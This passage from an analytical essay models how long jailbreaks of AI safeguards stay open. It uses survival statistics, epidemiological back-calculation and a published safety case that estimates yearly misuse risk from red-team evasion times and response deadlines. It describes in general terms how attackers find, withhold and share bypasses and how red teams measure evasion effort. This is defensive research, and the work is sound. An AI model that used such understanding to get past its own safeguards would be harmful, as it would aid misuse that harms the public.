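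Replacing the model closes any bypass that doesn't work on its successor, but people then start searching a new system. In the table, replacement increases exposure because an average of only 0.05 bypasses are open after six months, which leaves almost nothing to close. Replacement helps more when attackers are holding old bypasses. Suppose attackers withhold a tenth of them, as before, and the developer replaces the model at the end of month 12. If no bypass works on the new model, the replacement removes about 2.4 of the 5.0 bypass-months.

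**Transfer to the successor.** If half the open bypasses still work on the new model, that saving is halved, to about 1.2. The new model can also launch with a bypass already open. If an average of 0.25 are open at the changeover and 60% carry over (another invented figure), the new model has a 14% chance of having an open bypass on its first day, before anyone has searched it. Bypasses can also come from unrelated models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks that worked on leading systems after people found them on small open-weight models.

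### Estimating the rates from dated reports

A developer with a complete record could estimate r by dividing the number of discoveries by the time observed. Severe bypasses are rare, however, so the estimate would be imprecise. If people discover three in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the expected yearly number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and the chance of at least one discovery in a year runs from 46% to nearly 100%. Dividing the year into three periods to see how r changes would leave about one discovery in each, which is too few to show a trend. The developer would have to combine data from several models or use milder bypasses as a guide to how the rate changes.

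Estimating w requires the start and end of each window. A bypass that is still open is right-censored, as in the repair-time calculation. The start is usually interval-censored. In the earlier example of a model released on March 1 and repaired on June 14, suppose conversation records show that someone first used the jailbreak on May 20. The window then lasted between 25 and 105 days.

Windows may also differ by severity. McQueen and colleagues found that highly severe software flaws stayed secret for 133 days on average, compared with 110 for moderately severe ones, though they suspected the difference might be a quirk of their data. Talokar and colleagues gave each harmful request its own baseline hazard so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort their comparison of languages. A developer comparing repair methods could likewise give each severity level its own baseline.

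#### Missing recent discoveries

A developer's record of reported bypasses omits those that nobody has reported yet, most of which will be recent. Suppose that by the end of June the developer knows of two bypasses discovered in May, and past experience suggests that it hears about 40% of a month's discoveries by the end of the following month. The best estimate of May's total is 2/0.4 = 5, so three are probably still unreported. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* makes this kind of correction for infections that doctors haven't yet reported.

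The delays in such a record are biased too. A bypass discovered a month ago appears only if someone reported it within a month, so recent delays look short. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Modeling delay to diagnosis for Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a remedy from AIDS research, which is to analyze the delays in reverse time, starting from the report. The missing long delays then become late entries, which standard survival methods can handle. But no method can estimate how many delays are longer than the period the record covers.

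#### When the fixes don't match the discoveries

Sometimes an analyst has a list of discovery dates and a list of repair dates but doesn't know which repair closed which bypass. *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020) describes a result by Brown for this situation. For each repair, find the time since the most recent discovery of any bypass. This gap is longer than x only if the repaired bypass was more than x old and nobody discovered another one in the meantime. With a steady discovery rate,

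P(gap > x) = P(W > x) × exp(−rx)

Suppose people discover one bypass a month, and the gap is longer than half a month for 40% of repairs. Then the share of bypasses that lasted more than half a month is P(W > 0.5) = 0.4 × exp(0.5), or about 66%, although the analyst can't tell which ones they were. A reliable estimate would require data from dozens of repairs.

#### Working backward from reports

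Often only the report dates are available. Epidemiologists had a similar problem with HIV, because doctors recorded AIDS diagnoses but not the infections that had occurred years earlier. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* explains their solution, called back-calculation. Let I(s) be the rate of new infections at time s and f the probability density of the delay. The rate of diagnoses at time t is then

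A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) × f(t − s) ds

If the distribution f of the time from infection to diagnosis is known, an analyst can find the infection rate I that best fits the rate of diagnoses A. For jailbreaks, I would be the discovery rate, A the rate of reports, and f the distribution of the time from discovery to report.

The method fails if both I and f are unknown. *Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework* states that the same diagnoses cannot determine both. Suppose a developer receives an average of one bypass report a month. People might be discovering one bypass a month and reporting it after three days, or after six months. *Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (2023) includes a theorem that if arrivals to an infinite-server queue form a Poisson process, departures do too. Here discoveries are the arrivals and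 reports are the departures, so if discoveries form a Poisson process with a steady rate, the report dates follow the same pattern for either delay. But the average number of unreported bypasses is 0.1 with the three-day delay and six with the six-month delay.

Additional information about each case can break the tie. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium* used each patient's clinical stage at diagnosis. It assumed a median delay from infection to diagnosis of ten years for patients who already had AIDS and three months for those with signs of recent infection, then estimated the remaining delays together with the infection rate. A developer might use its conversation records the same way. A jailbreak that hundreds of accounts are using when the report arrives is probably older than one that a single account has tried. The developer would first need some jailbreaks with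 known discovery dates, to learn how quickly use tends to grow.

### What outsiders can't estimate

Outsiders lack the developer's records, and public discovery dates are unreliable even for software flaws. McQueen and colleagues found that the government database listed discovery dates for only a small fraction of flaws, and that many of those dates were the same as the publication date or close to it.

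An outsider also can't separate the discovery rate from the share of discoveries that people report. One report a month could mean one discovery a month that is always reported, or ten a month with nine unreported. A fall in reports might mean the safeguards have improved or more people are withholding what they find. The dates don't show how much of a change in the discovery rate comes from search effort, either.

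Estimates of withheld software exploits show how wide the uncertainty can be. Frei divided the $25 million that the US National Security Agency reportedly planned to spend on exploits in 2013 by their going prices, then applied an average life of 312 days. This gave a range of 86 to 541 exploits in hand on any given day. The Intercept reports a separate estimate that puts the US government's stockpile between two dozen and 225, based partly on how many flaws bug bounties attract.

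The overlap method described earlier can also estimate the size of a hidden stock, but the estimate depends on the rediscovery rate chosen. Suppose that in one year honest researchers report one jailbreak that attackers had been withholding. This suggests that attackers held about 18 jailbreaks at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, or about five at Android's rate of 21.9%. An outsider would rarely learn of the overlap, because only the developer can check whether someone had already used a newly reported jailbreak.

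Outsiders can measure the windows of public jailbreaks by retesting a collection of them every week, adding new ones as they appear, and recording how many still work. *Nonparametric estimation of service time distribution in the M/G/∞ queue* (2015) shows that the correlation between such counts at different times reveals the distribution of the windows, because the count changes slowly when windows are long. *Nonparametric estimation of service time characteristics in infinite-server queues* (2018) extends the approach to arrival rates that change over time. With repeated tests of individual jailbreaks, an analyst could also use ordinary survival methods, treating each failure as interval-censored between two weekly tests. Both approaches would measure windows from publication, so they would omit any earlier period when only an attacker knew the jailbreak.

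## How much harm can follow before a fix arrives?

A bypass leads to harm only if it keeps working for as long as an attacker needs it. In the hypothetical year described above, people discover an average of three severe bypasses, and each window lasts half a month on average. Suppose the windows are exponentially distributed and an attacker gets each bypass as soon as someone discovers it. If the attacker needs d months of continuous access, a given window is long enough with probability exp(−2d). The chance that at least one window in the year is long enough is

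1 − exp(−3 × exp(−2d))

| Continuous access needed | Original example | Repairs twice as fast | Half as many discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| Two weeks | 70% | 38% | 45% |
| One month | 33% | 5% | 18% |
| Two months | 5% | 0.1% | 3% |

Faster repairs cut the two-month risk by a factor of about 50 but barely change the one-day risk. Making bypasses harder to find does more to reduce the risk from an attacker who needs only a day.

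A few slow repairs can also matter a lot. With the uneven windows used earlier (0.1 months for 90% of bypasses and 4.1 months for the rest), the chance of a window longer than two months would be 26% instead of 5%.

### From evasion time to expected harm

Real attackers differ in how long they will work, and more work improves their chances without guaranteeing success. Clymer and colleagues account for both in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured, for example, in deaths or money. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

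The calculation needs seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time people invest in an attempt | Expert judgment |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgment |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
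| Q | Harmful requests per day that a novice makes to that assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |

The curve E(r) shows the effort needed to evade safeguards. To measure it, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the likely routes to harm, and red team members try to get them answered, in any order. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning as helpful as an answer from the unprotected model. The developer then adds time for account bans, combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them.

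An ideal universal jailbreak would take a lot of work to find, but almost none to use on each later request. Results from Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 suggest that later requests can still take hours. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four participants who got answers to all eight questions took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Even after the seventh answer, they needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. The answers they got scored about 70% as high as an unprotected model's, although participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

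At three hours per further answer, 180 answers would take more than 500 hours. That extrapolation is uncertain because people might get faster with practice. A real attacker would also lack the challenge's automatic grading and might not know which answers were wrong.

The next step converts evasion time into a lower chance of success. Without safeguards, a novice makes r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer, so

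p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_post is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. Expected harm per year, called annualized risk, is then

R_post = aD × ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = aD × ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and the assistant's contribution, or uplift, is R_post − R_none.

The paper's second integral contains p_pre where it should contain p_none. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text defines R_none as the risk with no assistant deployed. As printed, the formula would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

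In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year, and each successful attempt does $10 million of damage. Every 60 days, half of those still working give up. Only those who finish the necessary work can succeed, and their chance is 10%. The work takes 240 days without AI, or 60 days with an assistant that has no safeguards, at three requests a day. If the assistant has safeguards, evading them adds another 60 days.

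| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per year | Annualized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 240 | 6.25% | 0.125 | $1.25 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 25% | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 50% | 1.0 | $10 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $3.75 million a year, compared with $8.75 million without safeguards.

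These equations can underestimate the number of successes in two ways. If evasion took 300 days, the formula would give 0.03 successes a year, fewer than with no assistant at all. In reality, people would stop using the assistant, so p_post should never fall below p_none. Replacing E(r) with its average can also make the estimate too low. If half the novices evaded the safeguards immediately and the other half needed 180 extra days, there would be 0.56 successes a year, but giving everyone the average delay of 90 days would produce an estimate of 0.35.

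### A universal jailbreak appears

To find out how quickly a developer would need to respond, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Misuse attempts begin at random times, and people whose attempts are already underway when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. The simulation matches their current chance of success to the same chance on the curve for an unprotected assistant, and they follow that curve from then on.

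In the invented example, someone who has worked against the safeguards for 60 days has made as much progress as someone who has used an unprotected assistant for 30 days. When the jailbreak appears, the first person needs 30 more days instead of 60.

Risk rises gradually because at first nobody has used the jailbreak for long. As the weeks pass, people have had easy access for a larger part of each attempt. Risk levels off once people are finishing attempts that the safeguards never delayed. The next table applies the simulation's rules to the invented example and gives successes as a yearly rate.

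| Days since the jailbreak appeared | Never fixed | Fixed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The fix stops the rise, but the rate stays at 0.71 for another two months because people keep what they have already learned.

If the developer's limit were 0.8 successes a year, an unfixed jailbreak would push the rate past that limit on day 41, so a 30-day response would be fast enough. If the limit were 0.6, the rate would pass it on day 16, and a 30-day response would be too slow.

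In the simulation run that Clymer and colleagues published, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. They conclude that a one-month response would be sufficient in that case. The three months come from example parameters and don't describe any actual model, and the one month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a real developer would need to notice and reduce the risk. If a developer took a month to respond after noticing the jailbreak, it would have at most two of the three months to notice it.

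#### Two problems with the timing

The published pseudo-code appears to count some progress twice. It adds a person's chance of success before the jailbreak to a later chance that already includes the earlier one. Someone with a 4% chance when the jailbreak appeared would immediately be assigned an 8% chance. If the program behind the published graph contains the same error, the correct delay would be longer than three months.

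The other problem makes the delay look too long. The pseudo-code counts a success on the day the person stops working, but a real attacker could act as soon as they were able to. In the invented example, the jailbreak doubles everyone's speed, so the rate of successes would immediately double from 0.5 to 1 a year, passing the limit of 0.8 on the first day. The rate would reach 2 just before day 60, as people who were already partway through finished early, and then settle at 1. A developer relying on such a simulation would need to count each success on the day harm could begin.

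### Watching and patching

The one-month response works only if the developer notices the risk rising. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working throughout the deployment, for months if necessary. Its members may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers could. Contractors receive a bonus for increasing the estimated risk. They own no shares in the developer, because shareholders might prefer a successful launch to finding an embarrassing problem.

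Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, according to its February 2026 risk report. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months, so automation could make continuous testing much faster.

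In 2025, Anthropic said that analyzing conversations after the fact might help it measure the rate of jailbreak discovery. By February 2026, it had given this analysis a lower priority for biological and chemical misuse because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. Without this analysis, a developer would depend more on its red team finding the same jailbreaks that attackers find.

#### The daily patch

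The hypothetical developer's daily updates use jailbreaks that its output classifiers detect or that people report or post online. The one-month response is separate and is for threats that routine updates can't control. If every jailbreak stopped working after a day, a novice who made three requests a day and needed 180 answers would need 60 jailbreaks. If each update had only a 10% chance of stopping a jailbreak (an invented figure), jailbreaks would last ten days on average and the novice would need about six.

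Daily patching is hard to test realistically because a red team member who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice, by contrast, benefits from only a few answers a day, so their test runs the update every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first.

If jailbreaks are rare, the main test will produce too few updates to judge how well patching works. The developer can then test patching separately by making many variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red team members. This yields more data from each discovery, but the variations all come from the same jailbreak, so they provide little evidence of how the patch process would handle an unfamiliar one. The test also starts with a jailbreak the developer already knows about.

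A 24-hour repair is ambitious even for a known jailbreak. Sangfor's automated repairs, described earlier, took 16 or 24 hours from when staff began confirming a threat. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned on 1 to 10 days for many classifier adjustments and weeks to months for attacks that required new defenses. If a repair would take longer than the one-month limit, the hypothetical developer would have to restrict access to the model.

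The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. The evidence that they will is the developer's own commitments and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different kind of failure, in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. This isn't evidence that anyone misused the access, but the classifiers did not make evasion any harder for those users.

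### Do attackers act separately?

In the model, attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can choose conservative values.

Expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the average result, whether or not the attempts are independent. An average of 0.5 successes a year could mean independent attacks, with a 39% chance of at least one in any year, or groups of five successes about once a decade. But five attacks at once could overwhelm emergency services and do more than five times the damage of one. The model doesn't account for this because it uses a fixed D.

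Attackers can also help one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking. If ten people share a jailbreak that took 60 days to develop, the development time averages six days per person. A red team whose members work separately would overestimate the effort such a group needs.

Uneven timing affects the yearly total only if attempts tend to happen while a bypass is open. They probably do, because a published jailbreak might encourage people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak's release doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. If the release doubled the number of new attempts in the invented example, the rate would eventually reach 2 a year instead of 1. But newcomers would need 60 days to finish the work, so a fix on day 30 would arrive before any of them succeeded.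 If they needed only one day, they would add to the harm almost immediately.

### Who uses a model like this?

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the safety case, expects other people to adapt it, according to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. No AI company appears to have published a version with its own figures. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is largely qualitative because the company doubted that anyone could ground such risk estimates in solid real-world statistics. Clymer and colleagues agree that the inputs are highly uncertain and call their model a "toy model", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

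Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have tested it on AI-assisted hacking. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. AI can change any of these, whereas in the safety case it affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that encouraged more people to try would therefore raise the risk in their model, but it would raise the risk in the safety case only if the developer also raised *a*.

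Murray and colleagues also warn that people who quantify safety cases often assume the supporting arguments are independent, which is different from assuming independence between attackers. High confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in every argument. If a case rested on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. Claims that relied on the same mistaken expert could fail together, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer. Murray and colleagues represent uncertainty with ranges and thousands of random draws, but they concede that their method doesn't fully solve this problem.

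### Slow and fast harms

Anthropic's planning focuses on harms that take a long time to carry out. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that AI would contribute to the risk from biological and similar weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. In its February 2026 risk report, the company expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a developer could discover a jailbreak and cut off help before the person had finished.

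However, a project can take months even if the attacker needs the model only briefly. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It considers sustained assistance more useful but isn't confident about this, and it says its safeguards would offer less certain protection if brief access were enough. Someone who needs only one session belongs in the one-day row of the table that began this section, however long the project takes. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that a novice gains nothing from extra answers on the same day.

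Other harms happen quickly. Anthropic's proposed severity scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating for a single sufficiently dangerous output, such as a serious new vulnerability in widely used software. Even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak could produce that output, and the attacker would still know about the vulnerability after the jailbreak was fixed. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response is too slow if an attacker can do large-scale harm within days. They say developers probably couldn't update safeguards quickly enough in such cases, and leave the problem for future work.

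Faster repairs still reduce harms that are individually small but happen repeatedly. Suppose scammers using an open bypass cause $100,000 of damage a day. The original example has an expected open time of 1.5 bypass-months, or about 46 days, so the damage would be $4.6 million a year. Halving the repair time would halve that, though it wouldn't prevent the first scam.

Developers have to deal with all these kinds of misuse at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including fraud, hacking and biological misuse. A single response deadline would be too slow for some kinds of misuse or needlessly disruptive for others.

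Where no response could be fast enough, the remaining options are to make bypasses rarer, give fewer people access, or limit the damage through measures outside the AI system. As an example of the last option, Clymer and colleagues suggest using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. In their equations, such measures lower the damage per success or the chance of success, even on the day a jailbreak appears.
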